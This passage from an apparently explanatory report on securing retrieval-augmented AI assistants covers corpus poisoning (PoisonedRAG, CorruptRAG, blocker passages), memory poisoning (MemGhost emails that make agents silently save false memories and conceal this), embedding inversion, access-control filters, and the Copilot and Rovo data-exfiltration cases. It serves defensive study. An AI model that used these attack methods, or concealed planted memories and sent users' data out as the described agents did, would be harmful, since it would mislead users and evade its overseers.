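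For each of 100 questions, Zou and colleagues planted five such passages in a collection of 2,681,468. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, then gave the attacker's answer 97 percent of the time. The rate was 99 percent in a collection of 5.2 million passages and 91 percent in one of 8.8 million. A large collection offers little protection because a planted passage competes only with the few others on its subject. Ordinary quality tests would probably miss the attack, because the passages made without knowledge of the retriever changed none of the answers to 1,000 other questions.

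The set-up favoured the attacker, however, because with five planted passages and k = 5, the model often had no genuine evidence to read. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that such a test shows whether a model follows the attacker's documents but not whether it can weigh conflicting ones. When Zou and colleagues raised k to 50, so that at most a tenth of the passages were planted, the attack still succeeded 41 percent of the time on one dataset. They also counted as a success any reply that contained the target answer, even one that mentioned it only to reject it. Their manual check lowered the rate for GPT-4 from 97 to 92 percent, so this inflated the result only slightly.

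Simple defences did little. Rephrasing each question before the search cut the attack's success rate from 97 to 87 percent. Removing duplicates had no effect because the LLM had worded each planted passage differently. Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, could not remove the planted passages without also rejecting many clean ones.

### Attacks with a single passage

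Later attacks needed less access. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants one passage per question. The passage gives the false answer and describes the true one as outdated, which undermines every genuine passage beside it. *ToxicRAG* (2026) is also limited to one document per question and works with the same two conditions.

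Korn tested CorruptRAG on 921 questions against four application designs, all built on GPT-5-mini. The standard design, which searches once and then answers, gave the attacker's answer 81.9 percent of the time. A recursive design, in which the model writes code to go through all the text on a topic, did so 24.4 percent of the time. Both answered about 92 percent of the questions correctly when no passage was planted. A third design gave each passage to a separate instance of the model and had the instances debate. It failed to answer 41.4 percent of questions even with no planted passage, though Korn warns that differences from the original debate system may partly explain this.

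Korn also compared CorruptRAG with a plain false passage. When the retriever returned the planted text, most of CorruptRAG's advantage in three of the four designs came from the wording that discredits other sources. Better search would not fix that part of the problem. The questions came from Wikipedia, so the model may have known many of the answers from its training. A company assistant could be easier to fool, because its model can't know from training whether an engineer fixed a fault in Leeds on Tuesday.

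### What a re-ranker stops

Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary re-ranker blocks many of the older attacks. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, with Llama 3 8B as the answering model and five planted passages per question.

| Attack | Without re-ranker | With re-ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 67.2 | 2.4 |
| Plain false passage | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6 | 34.8 |
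| CorruptRAG, fluent version | 85.0 | 27.2 |
| New attack, re-ranker unknown | 91.8 | 63.0 |
| New attack, tuned to the re-ranker | 82.2 | 72.2 |

The retriever compares vectors computed separately for the question and the passage, while the re-ranker processes both texts together and can give a low score to a passage with a question pasted awkwardly on the front. Yang and colleagues also trained the re-ranker on clean examples from the same subject area and appended the question to every candidate before scoring, which cancelled the advantage of copying it. A company that installs a stock re-ranker without these steps may get less protection.

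Their new attack writes the false passage as a direct, confident encyclopedia entry that stays on the subject. A tuned version also changes about 1 percent of the characters to raise the passage's score. This tuning requires a copy of a re-ranker, though not necessarily the victim's. On one dataset, passages tuned to one re-ranker succeeded 72.8 percent of the time against it and 65.8 percent of the time against another. Using one tuned passage instead of five succeeded 58.6 percent of the time on the dataset in the table.

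Two specialised defences reduced the rate for the tuned attack but made answering much slower. RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, lowered it from 72.2 to 69.2 percent. TrustRAG, which removes suspicious clusters of passages and checks the rest against the model's own knowledge, lowered it to 48.0 percent. Answering 100 questions took 3.4 minutes without a defence, 25.3 with RobustRAG and 16.8 with TrustRAG. The answering models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and got fewer than half of the questions right even without an attack, so these results are better for comparing defences than for predicting how often a current product would fail.

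### A false fact without an instruction

Suppose the supplier owes Maria's company a penalty for slow repairs and falsely tells her by email that its engineers restored the Leeds connection on Tuesday. The email contains no hidden text and no instructions for the assistant. The retriever returns it, the model reports that the fault is fixed, and the assistant opens no ticket.

The supplier's lie would work even on a model that separates instructions from data perfectly, because the developers want the model to use emails as information. Prompt injection would fail against such a model, so the lie isn't prompt injection, even though an outsider's text has controlled the result. The prompt builder's defences therefore don't help. Role markers would correctly label the email as data, and a detector such as PIShield would correctly find no instruction in it.

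Zou and colleagues also distinguish malicious instructions from malicious knowledge, and the re-ranker results suggest that the distinction matters in practice. Re-ranking almost eliminated planted instructions but stopped only about a quarter of the otherwise successful attacks that used plain false passages, because a re-ranker measures only relevance and a false passage on the right subject is still relevant.

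CorruptRAG is closer to the boundary because its passages influence which sources the model treats as correct, but by the same test it is still poisoning. A genuine handbook page may correctly describe an older page as obsolete, and even the ideal model would have to take such a claim into account.

The answer would have been just as wrong if the supplier had made an honest mistake. Korn uses the plain false passage to represent the incorrect entries and conflicting policies that companies have even without an attacker. No retriever can establish whether the Leeds connection works. The developers can have the assistant check the network team's monitoring system before it treats the fault as closed, or at least have it tell Maria that the claim comes from the supplier.

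### Passages that prevent an answer

An attacker may only want to stop the assistant from answering. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts attacks by whether they damage integrity, availability or confidentiality, and passages that block answers damage availability. Yang and colleagues cite work by Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025) on "blocker documents" that jam a RAG system in this way.

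A blocking passage has to meet the same two conditions, with a refusal as the target answer. Developers often make this easier with the sensible instruction to admit when the passages don't contain an answer, as Zou and colleagues did in their test system. A passage can then trigger a refusal by making the evidence look insufficient or the subject look unsafe to discuss. Maria would see a message that the assistant found nothing about Leeds and would probably assume that nobody had written anything down.

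Some defences against false answers could make it easier for an attacker to block answers altogether. If an application declines to answer whenever its sources disagree, an attacker only has to create a disagreement. Such caution can also leave questions unanswered when there is no attack. In Korn's tests, the debate design failed to answer many questions even on clean text.

### Deleted and outdated documents

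The index holds copies of passages, so when someone deletes a file from the company's document store, its passages stay searchable until the retriever's code detects the deletion and removes each of them. If ingestion didn't store a document identifier with every passage, the code can't reliably find them. Some vector databases also only mark an entry as deleted at first and erase it later. If an HR employee uploads a salary list to a shared folder by mistake and removes it an hour later, the salaries may therefore remain in the index.

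Outdated documents cause wrong answers instead of leaks. Similarity scores don't factor in dates, and the 2023 and 2026 versions of a handbook page have nearly identical vectors. Both can rank high, so the model receives two contradictory procedures and has less room in its context for other material.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list stale documents as a weakness of retrieval and freshness checks as a defence. Just before the prompt builder runs, the code looks up the source document of each selected passage and drops the passage if the document is gone or has a newer version. With k = 5, this adds five lookups per question, which take little compute compared with a call to the model. Permissions can also go out of date, which is a problem for the access-control filter.

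### Text recovered from embeddings, and open databases

A stored embedding preserves the meaning of its passage, so it is not anonymous, even though it looks like meaningless numbers. Someone with a stolen embedding and the model that produced it can write several guesses about the passage, such as a redundancy plan or an office move, embed them and see which lands closest. In embedding inversion, a trained model automates this by proposing a text, comparing its embedding with the stolen one and revising the text until the two nearly match. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider what an embedding reveals through its nearest neighbours to be a privacy risk, even when the language model itself is safe.

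In many applications, an attacker who steals the database doesn't need inversion to recover the text, because the database stores each passage beside its vector for the prompt builder to use. Inversion matters more when a company keeps the text on its own systems and sends only the vectors to an outside service. Those vectors need the same protection as the documents.

An index is easiest to steal when it is exposed to the internet without a password. Some vector databases accept any connection by default, which is convenient for local development, but on a public server it may let anyone download every passage and add new ones. Direct write access also makes the retrieval condition easy to meet. In the worked example, the attacker had to find words whose embedding was (0.8, 0.6), but an attacker who can write to the database can often attach that vector to any text. A re-ranker might still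 reject the passage, because it scores the text rather than the stored vector.

An open database is an ordinary configuration error that the company can fix completely. The database needs a password, a private network, and separate accounts for the ingestion code and the assistant, with write access only for the ingestion code.

### Memory that carries planted text forward

Many assistants keep a long-term memory of the user's preferences and past work, often in a vector database. This memory is in effect a second index, which the assistant writes to. Microsoft (2026) describes memory poisoning as an outsider putting unauthorised instructions or "facts" into the memory, which the assistant then treats as the user's own preferences.

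Some companies already try to plant instructions in AI assistants' memory. According to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found more than 50 examples from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies had added "Summarize with AI" buttons to their pages. Clicking a button opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in, including an instruction to remember something in the company's favour.

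*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a single email can do the same without a click. The attack, MemGhost, targets personal agents such as OpenClaw that read the user's mail and keep notes between sessions. The email has to make the agent save a false memory, keep the agent's visible reply from revealing this, and change what the agent does in a later session. The attacker never sees the victim's agent and gets one attempt, so the researchers trained a model to write the emails by having it practise on a local copy of a typical agent.

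The researchers sent the emails through a real mail server and tested 56 false memories that had not been used in the training. When OpenClaw checked mail in the background, all three steps succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases with GPT-5.4 and 71.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A plain request to silently save the memory failed every time against both models, so the attack depended on emails that made the memory look worth keeping. It worked in 85.7 percent of cases when the researchers replaced OpenClaw's text files with Mem0, a vector-based memory system. This is a laboratory result, but it holds across several agents, so no single patch would fix it. For wider testing, *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,227 hand-checked cases of poisoned memory.

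MemGhost uses injection to poison the agent's memory. An ideal separation of instructions and data would prevent the email from getting the agent to write a memory the user never asked for, but it doesn't help once the memory is stored. In next week's prompt, the text appears as something the assistant knows about Maria, with nothing to show that it came from the supplier. If the false memory is that Maria trusts this supplier's repair reports, the assistant may stop checking them.

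Existing defences mostly missed the attack. A detector that inspected each email missed 91.6 percent of attacks. A monitor that reviewed the agent's whole run missed 93.5 percent on OpenClaw, but only 40.4 percent on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit. Zhang and colleagues got better results with a much simpler measure, having the user ask the agent to list what it had checked and done. With OpenClaw and GPT-5.4, the attack's full success rate fell from 75.0 percent in ordinary conversation to 1.8 percent. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9 percent of cases, but its reply now usually revealed the attack. This helps only if the user reads the reply and deletes the memory, and nobody may be reading when the agent works in the background.

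### Matching defences to failures

The most common proposals are to label each passage with its source, restrict who can write to the index, and check passages at retrieval time. The table shows how much each would help Maria's company.

| Failure | Source labels | Write restrictions | Checks at retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | some help | good for the handbook, poor for email | some help |
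| Blocking passage | some help | good for the handbook, poor for email | some help, but may cause more refusals |
| Deleted or outdated document | needed for the check to work | no help | good |
| Text recovered from embeddings | no help | no help | no help |
| Database open to the internet | no help | good against planting, no help against theft | little help |
| Poisoned memory | good if the label survives saving | good | some help |

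Source labels work best when ordinary code acts on them, because the model may ignore a label that is only another line in the prompt. Code can cap the number of passages by outsiders, for example at two out of five. Zou and colleagues found that their attack succeeded more often as planted passages filled more of the five places. A cap should therefore reduce the risk, but it can't remove it, since CorruptRAG often succeeded with one planted passage in ten. Labels also help after an attack, because the company can use them to find and delete everything from the same sender.

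Write restrictions suit documents that few people need to edit. The company can require a second person to approve changes to the handbook, which would stop most outsiders and some dishonest employees. Email can't work this way, because its purpose is to accept text from strangers. The company could keep outside mail in a separate index and search it only when a question needs it. But Maria's question about the supplier does need it, so she would still be exposed. EchoLeak also depended on Copilot retrieving an outsider's email.

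Retrieval checks work best on questions that code can answer by lookup, such as whether a document still exists. They are much worse at judging whether a fluent passage is true. A re-ranker is still worth having because it improves ordinary answers and stops the crudest attacks.

The company could block the assistant from saving memories while outside text is in the context window. This would have stopped the MemGhost emails, but the assistant could no longer note a delivery date from a supplier's message. It would not stop the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because their prompts arrive as if Maria had typed them. To stop those, the assistant would also have to show Maria each new memory and save it only if she approves.

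## Access-control filters: deciding whose data may be used

A retriever ranks passages by how well they match a question, and a salary list matches a question about salaries no matter who asks it. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) put 300 synthetic documents from three tenants (groups that share a system but should not see each other's data) into one index, and had users of one tenant ask for another's documents. Without a permission check, 98 to 100 percent of these questions returned at least one forbidden passage, compared with none when there was a check.

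In their notation, the application may use document d to answer query q from user u only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

where θ is a minimum score and P is the permission rule. The retriever computes the first condition, and the access-control filter has to supply the second. Speed is no reason to leave it out. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, most of it spent asking the login server who the user was, while the model took seconds to answer.

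### Three places to put the check

The first option is to filter before the search. During ingestion, the code copies each document's permissions onto its passages as labels. Maria's search then includes a filter for her groups, so the database ranks only passages whose labels match one of them.

Many vector databases apply the condition during the search. A common type of index links each vector to its near neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the question's vector. If Maria can't read most of the neighbours, the search has to examine more candidates to find enough that she can read. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) calls such an index impure, and the search's candidate list has to grow linearly with the impurity.

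Filtering after the search is easier to build. The retriever searches everything, and ordinary code then drops the passages that Maria is not allowed to see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this design as insufficient on its own, because the database has already returned the forbidden passages and a single bug can pass them to the model.

A company can also build a separate index for each group and search only those for Maria's groups. This duplicates every passage that several groups can read. Building one index for each exact combination of groups avoids the duplicates, but ten groups can form 1,023 combinations. *HONEYBEE* (2025) found that dividing an index by user instead of by role could take more than 50 times the storage and make searches less than twice as fast.

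| Design | Main cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before or during the search | correct, current labels on every passage | passages with wrong or outdated labels |
| Filter after the search | too few results for users with little access | everything the search found, if the filter has a bug |
| Separate index for each group | duplicate storage, and code to merge results | a whole index, if the code picks the wrong one |

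*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines all three for an insurance company's assistant: label filters in the search, a second check on the results, and a separate index for the most restricted documents. This is sensible unless the second check reads the same labels as the first, in which case one wrong label makes both fail.

Enforcing the condition in the database is safer than relying on the application. If every query in the application has to include the condition, a developer will eventually forget it in one of them. With row-level security, an administrator attaches the rule to the database table, so a query that omits the condition still returns only permitted rows. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) simulated filter bugs in application code, and 0.2 percent of 1,000 queries leaked another tenant's data. With row-level security, none did. At that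 0.2 percent rate, a company with 10,000 questions a day would have 20 leaks a day, but the rate depends on which bugs were simulated and doesn't predict how often a real application would leak.

### Why filtering afterwards returns too little

Suppose Maria may read 50 of 1,000 documents and the search returns 10. If a document's rank is unrelated to her permissions, each result has a 5 percent chance of being one she may read. The filter then leaves

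10 × 0.05 = 0.5 documents on average,

and the chance that it leaves none is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

In about six out of ten searches, the model would receive no documents, even if there were useful ones that Maria can read at rank 11 and below. The search would have to return 200 documents to leave ten permitted ones on average.

In a real company, how high a document ranks for a query is usually related to whether the user may read it, because sales staff mostly ask about sales. Maria would get better results than this on her usual subjects, and worse results on a subject that other departments write most about.

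Arceo and Narsing measured the effect with a database that can't filter during the search. They used recall at 5, the share of the five best permitted passages that the user gets. Recall was 1.000 with 100 passages in the index, 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. It fell in inverse proportion to the size of the index, as expected if the search always fetches the same number of candidates. Databases that filtered during the search kept full recall.

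To a developer, this looks like a broken search. The assistant probably worked well in testing, since developers often test with accounts that can read everything, and the complaints come later from the staff with the least access. The developer can quickly stop the complaints by treating passages without a label as public, replacing document permissions with broader department permissions, or running the search under an administrator's account. Any of these changes improves answers immediately, but the resulting leak may go unnoticed for months.

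A safer remedy is to keep fetching candidates until ten permitted ones are found, but this is slow for people with little access. For someone who can read one document in a thousand, the system would have to fetch about 10,000 candidates. Unless the index is small, it is better to apply the access condition during the search.

### Traces of hidden records

Filtering records after retrieval can leak information even when the filter removes every forbidden record. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) reconstructed hidden database records from how long queries took.

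The first target was PostgreSQL, a widely used database. For simple comparisons, PostgreSQL may look up the matching rows before it checks permissions, because this is faster, even though its row-level security appears to filter first. A query that matches a hidden row therefore takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing, although both return an empty result. An attacker can use this difference to test whether any value lies in a range, then halve the range and repeat. Finding one nine-digit number among a billion possibilities takes about 30 steps.

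Each step has to be right. If the timing test is correct 99.9 percent of the time, all 30 steps succeed with probability 0.999^30, or about 97 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, that falls to 74 percent. On a test database of a million hospital patients, Espiritu and Cash reached about 99.9 percent accuracy by repeating each query at most four times, even on a busy server. The rule in that test looked up each doctor's clinic in another table. Timing was much noisier with a simpler type of rule.

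Researchers attacked two text-search systems, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, which rank documents using word statistics from the whole collection. A document hidden from a user still changes those statistics, so the scores of visible documents reveal words in the hidden one.

The risk to an assistant like Maria's is probably small. The attack needs many precise queries, and the seconds a model takes to answer would mask the timing differences. Espiritu and Cash also didn't test vector search. The risk is greater in an application that lets users, or a model acting for them, write their own database queries. The zero leakage rates from the other two studies count only the records a search returned, and Arceo and Narsing explicitly exclude timing attacks. A separate index avoids the problem because it contains no hidden records.

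### A sentence in the prompt is not access control

A developer may try to avoid building access-control filters by adding an instruction for the assistant, such as "show salaries only to managers". This instruction matters only if the salaries are already in the prompt, and anything in the prompt can reappear in an answer.

*Securing LLM Backed Systems* (Lee and Voicu, 2024), the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance on authorisation, advises against relying on the model to enforce access rules, because one successful prompt injection could bypass them. It recommends that code outside the model make the decision, using identity data that has never passed through the model. The model can't reliably tell who is a manager, because an email in the same prompt can claim that the user is one. An employee might not even need an injection to learn a colleague's salary. In a team of two, she could ask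 for the average salary and use her own to work out the other.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, likewise writes that prompting and guardrails "are not authorization mechanisms". *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) says the application should decide which data the model may use before the prompt is built.

Using a second model as the filter is also unreliable. In tests reported in *ARBITER* (2025), one model that checked answers for forbidden content was right 82 percent of the time, and another 52 percent. Newer models would presumably do better, but ordinary code can look up a permission without error if the record is correct, so there is little reason to accept a model's mistakes. A model is more useful as an extra check for sensitive text that nobody has labelled.

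An access-control filter outside the model works even if the model obeys an attacker. Arceo and Narsing made 90 injection attempts to retrieve another tenant's data. Between 62 and 80 percent of the attempts retrieved some of that data without the filter. None did with the filter in place, because the database never returned the data.

The filter can't stop a confused-deputy attack on Maria's own mail, because when the supplier's email triggers a search, that search runs with her permissions. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, makes the more general point that a system with no unauthorised retrieval can still disclose what it retrieved for an authorised user.

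### Permissions that go out of date

The permission labels in the index are copies, so they can be wrong as soon as someone changes the original permissions. Suppose Tom moves from finance to sales at 9 a.m., and the index next copies permissions at midnight. For 15 hours, the assistant will still answer his questions from finance documents he can no longer open directly.

The exposure grows with the delay and with the number of requests. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated software agents whose credentials an administrator had revoked, and found that the number of unauthorised operations was exactly

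N = v × Δ

where v is the number of operations per unit of time and Δ is the delay before the revocation takes effect. At 100 operations per time step, a delay of 60 steps allowed 6,000 operations and a delay of 5 steps allowed 500. The same formula gives a rough limit for searches. Tom might ask 4 questions an hour, or 60 before midnight. An agent that searches once a second on his behalf could make 54,000 searches, so a delay that is tolerable for a person may be far too long for an agent.

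More frequent copying shortens the delay, and the application can remove most of it by checking each retrieved passage against the original source under the user's own identity. AWS's *Authorizing access to data with RAG implementations* gives the example of Bob, who belongs to the sales team and to Project A and asks for the status of his project. A label filter removes Project B, which is labeled "highly confidential", but lets through Projects A and C. The application then queries the storage service for the folders Bob may read and drops any passage stored elsewhere, which removes Project C.

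The source check happens after the search, so by itself it would leave Bob with too few results. It works best after labels have narrowed down the passages. AWS notes that labels alone also work poorly for staff who belong to hundreds of groups. AWS's application reuses the list of folders until it requests a new one or the login token expires, so it can still miss a very recent change. If the source doesn't respond, the filter has to reject the passage. If a developer lets the passage through to keep the assistant running, everyone gets full access during an outage.

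### Whose identity the search uses

The ingestion code needs an account that can read every document it indexes. Developers sometimes use the same service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, to answer questions. Every search can then reach all the company's data, and the only protection left is whatever condition the developers remembered to add. Lee and Voicu warn against calling a data source with such a broad credential and relying on the model to withhold what the user shouldn't see.

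The application should pass Maria's own login token to the data source, which can then apply her permissions. If a database has no accounts for individual staff, the developer can give the service account as little access as possible and have ordinary code add Maria's identity to each query. Developers face the same choice between user and service identity for tools that take actions, such as the one that opens tickets.

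The code also has to get the tenant's identity from a trusted source. A search function might take two arguments, the search text and a tenant identifier. If the model fills in both, a user can claim to belong to another tenant, or an injected instruction can supply a different identifier. The filter then works as designed but applies the wrong tenant's permissions. To fix this, the developer removes the identifier from the function's description, so the model can't supply it, and has the code read it from the login session. For applications where a model writes SQL, Lee and Voicu recommend that code always add the condition on the tenant column and that the model write only parts of the query.

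Some searches fetch a single record by its number and skip the filter. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe a shop's public chatbot that took an order number from the customer's message and looked up the order without checking whose it was. It gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. The order numbers had a fixed prefix and six digits, which allows only a million combinations, and the shop didn't limit how many anyone could try. They don't mention a fix.

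This is an old flaw in web applications, usually known as an insecure direct object reference. Long random order numbers would make guessing impractical, but a number can still leak through a forwarded email. The full fix is to search for an order that matches both the requested number and the logged-in customer. A chatbot without a login can't make this check, so it shouldn't return personal details.

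### Answers that skip the filter

To save time and money, some applications store the model's answers and reuse them when someone asks a similar question. Suppose the head of HR asks whether any jobs in Leeds are at risk, and the assistant answers from a confidential redundancy plan. When Maria later asks much the same thing, the application finds the earlier question in its cache and returns the stored answer without running a search, so the filter has nothing to check.

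Lee and Voicu advise against caching any answer that draws on restricted data. A more flexible method is to store the list of source documents with each answer and reuse the answer only if the new user may read all of them. Answers drawn from the staff handbook could still be reused for everyone. Neither measure stops what Lee and Voicu call cache poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the answer to a common question and the cache repeats it to other users. Separate caches for each user would contain that attack but save much less money.

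A long conversation works like a private cache. If Tom asked about finance documents last week, the passages may still be in his conversation history, and the prompt builder will add them to today's prompt without a new search, even if he has since lost access. Arceo and Narsing recommend checking permissions again on every turn.

### A failed filter and a wrong permission

When an assistant reveals something it shouldn't, the company first has to check whether the user had recorded permission to see it at the time. If not, the filter failed and a developer has to fix it. If the user did have permission, the filter worked, but someone had granted too much access. For example, a manager may have put the redundancy plan in a folder that all staff can open. Changing the filter won't help in that case, because the error is in the original folder's permissions.

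Wrong permissions of this kind often existed for years without causing harm, because nobody looked in the folder. An assistant makes them much more dangerous, because Maria's question about Leeds may be enough to retrieve the plan even if she doesn't know it exists. Companies therefore have good reason to review widely shared folders before connecting an assistant to them.

A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows that one document can be subject to two separate restrictions. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent and Draft folders. Customers had set data loss prevention policies, which are rules about what software may do with labelled content, to keep Copilot from using such emails. Microsoft identified the fault on 21 January 2026 and has since deployed a fix.

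McMahon's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, since people may read their own sent emails and drafts. The permission filter worked, but the second restriction, on what Copilot could process, failed. Microsoft's statement fairly describes who could read the emails, but it doesn't settle whether the fault was harmless. Once a confidential email is in the context window, an instruction hidden in another document could cause Copilot to try to send it elsewhere, which a company may have set the policy to prevent.

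An access restriction can reveal information even when it works. In a test described in *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, an administrator sent a labelled email about a fictitious project and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. That reply is helpful when the user owns the email. But if Maria asked about redundancies in Leeds and got the same reply about someone else's document, she would learn most of what she wanted to know. When a user isn't allowed to read a document, the assistant should respond as if the document didn't exist.

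### One closed route and one open one

An administrator's restriction may block only one of several ways to do the same thing. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes this in Rovo, an assistant that works across Atlassian's ticket system Jira and its document system Confluence. Administrators can turn off web search for the whole organisation, but the setting did not disable a separate tool that opens web addresses. Rovo could therefore still contact outside websites, which many administrators would not expect.

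In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user uploads a file containing a hidden instruction and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. The instruction makes Rovo add the contents of tickets and documents to a URL on the attacker's website and open it, which sends the data to the attacker. Rovo opens the URL without asking for approval, and the attack worked with web search turned off. PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack. Sending the data requires no click, but the victim still has to give Rovo the poisoned content and make a request, as The Hacker News (2026) points out.

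PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, and Atlassian had still not fixed it when PromptArmor published its findings in August. The same month, the security firm Varonis disclosed a different attack on Rovo, in which a crafted link placed instructions in a user's session and Rovo's browsing agent sent data out. Atlassian has fixed this second flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

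Nothing in PromptArmor's account suggests that Rovo read documents the user couldn't open. The restriction on where data could go failed because Atlassian had applied it to one feature instead of to all outgoing requests. Putting the restriction in code that every outgoing request must pass through would be more reliable, because it would also cover tools added later.

The same mistake can occur inside a retriever. Some systems store facts as a graph, in which links connect related people, projects and documents. The retriever finds a starting point by similarity search and then follows the links. *post-graph-rag* (2026) warns that filtering only the search causes a subtle leak. The starting point belongs to the right user, but a link from it may lead to another user's data, and the prompt shows no difference between the two. That system therefore reapplies the filter each time it follows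 a link.

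## The tool orchestrator: turning model output into actions

Permission checks on stored data limit what Maria's assistant can read, but not what it does afterwards. When she asks it to open a ticket about the Leeds fault, the tool orchestrator turns generated text into a change in another system. Most of the orchestrator's flaws arise because code treats that text as trusted input.

### One call from start to finish

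Before the model can request a ticket, the orchestrator needs a list of the available tools. Many applications get this list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic proposed in 2024 for connecting models to tools. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and a client inside the application calls them. In July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported that its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

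Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on these calls, requires a server to give each tool a name and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments and their types. Servers usually supply a description too. The ticket tool might be called `create_ticket` and have text fields for the site and summary, plus a priority of low, normal or high. The prompt builder copies all of this into the context window, and the model uses it to choose a tool.

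The model then writes its tool call in an agreed format, but the call is still only text. A parser finds it in the model's output and converts it into data that a program can use. A schema check rejects the call if a required field is missing or a value has the wrong type. The dispatcher, which matches names to functions, sends the call to the right server. The server runs it and returns a result, which goes into the model's next input.

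If the call fails, the model usually gets the error too. The specification recommends this for errors the model could correct, such as a date in the past. Returning the error saves Maria from repeating herself, but it also gives a misled model several attempts to get past a check.

The dispatcher can also send a call to the wrong server. If two servers both offer a tool called `search`, a search of the company's tickets could go to an outside firm's server, along with whatever Maria typed. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends adding a server identifier to each tool's name, but warns against using the name a server gives itself, because two servers can choose the same one.

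Identifiers from earlier calls also need to be checked. The July 2026 version of MCP has no sessions, so a server that needs to keep data between calls, such as a half-completed order, returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. The identifier is in the model's context window, where an attacker's text could get the model to substitute a different one, so the server must confirm on every call that the user is allowed to use that identifier. The shop chatbot that gave out other customers' addresses lacked the same check on its order numbers.

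None of these steps establishes who wanted the call. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *ToFu* by asking a model to repeat text already formatted as a tool call. The model only copied the text, but the orchestrator treated the copy as a request and ran it with arguments the attacker had chosen. This worked in all six frameworks they tested, including LangGraph and CrewAI.

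### Why a valid request can still be unsafe

Suppose the assistant has another tool that reads files from the staff handbook folder. Its schema declares a single text field, `path`, and its description limits it to files in that folder. But a path can include `..`, which refers to the parent folder, so it can lead out of the handbook folder to the payroll file. Such a path is still text, so it passes the schema check, and the tool opens the file and reports success.

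A stricter schema helps with some arguments, such as by limiting a ticket's priority to three values. It can't guarantee that a path stays inside a folder, because that depends on what is on the disk. For example, a link in the handbook folder may lead outside it. The tool's own code has to work out the full path, follow any links and check that the result is inside the permitted folder. Developers often get this check wrong. If the permitted folder is `/data/handbook` and the code checks only that the full path begins with those characters, it will also accept `/data/handbook-drafts`.

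Ananto and colleagues built a fuzzer called ToFu to find tools that lack such checks. A fuzzer runs other software with large numbers of unusual inputs. Most fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool can open the payroll file without crashing. ToFu instead compares a tool's behaviour with the description its developer wrote for the model. If the description limits a path to one folder, ToFu counts any access outside that folder as a violation.

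ToFu has 74 checks. A typical check combines a kind of argument, such as a path or a web address, with hostile values to try and a rule for recognising a violation. An LLM reads the tool's description, selects the relevant checks and writes the first test inputs. It has no say in whether a violation occurred. Ordinary code varies the inputs for 60 seconds per tool and, for tools written in Python, records which files, processes and network connections the tool opens. Where it can't observe these, it relies on the outcome and reports a possible bug if

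V(x) ∧ ¬Reject(T(x))

This means that a check classifies input x as hostile (V), but tool T does not reject it.

The researchers ran ToFu on 273 open-source MCP servers with 3,405 tools between them, and it reported 508 possible bugs. They removed duplicates and false alarms by hand, which left 253 real bugs affecting 343 tools on 118 servers.

Although 43 percent of the servers had at least one bug, most of the bugs were less serious ones. In 115 cases, the tool repeated hostile text in its output without neutralising it, which does harm only if another program displays or runs that text. Another 58 bugs let a caller put forged lines in a log. The more serious bugs were 64 that gave access to files outside the permitted folder, seven that sent requests to addresses the tool should have refused, five that leaked data and three that ran operating-system commands.

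However, 343 out of 3,405 probably understates the share of faulty tools, because a typical run executed only about 1,500 of them. Many servers needed a login or an outside service the researchers didn't have. A clean result doesn't prove safety either. Three identical runs found noticeably different sets of bugs, and 22 of the 253 appeared only when the researchers ran the fuzzer for longer than a minute per tool. Some servers damaged the test machine. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions it didn't own.

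A developer who installs a third-party tool therefore can't assume that it works as described. If the tool doesn't check the path, the orchestrator has to check it, or the company should not use the tool.

### Five places where generated text does damage

The harm a bad argument can do depends on the sink that receives it. An early and well-known example is LangChain's calculator, LLMMathChain. To answer a word problem, the model wrote a short Python program, which LangChain then ran. Anyone who could influence the question could get the model to write a different program. This flaw, CVE-2023-29374, affected versions up to 0.0.131. LangChain later replaced the Python step with a library intended for numerical expressions.

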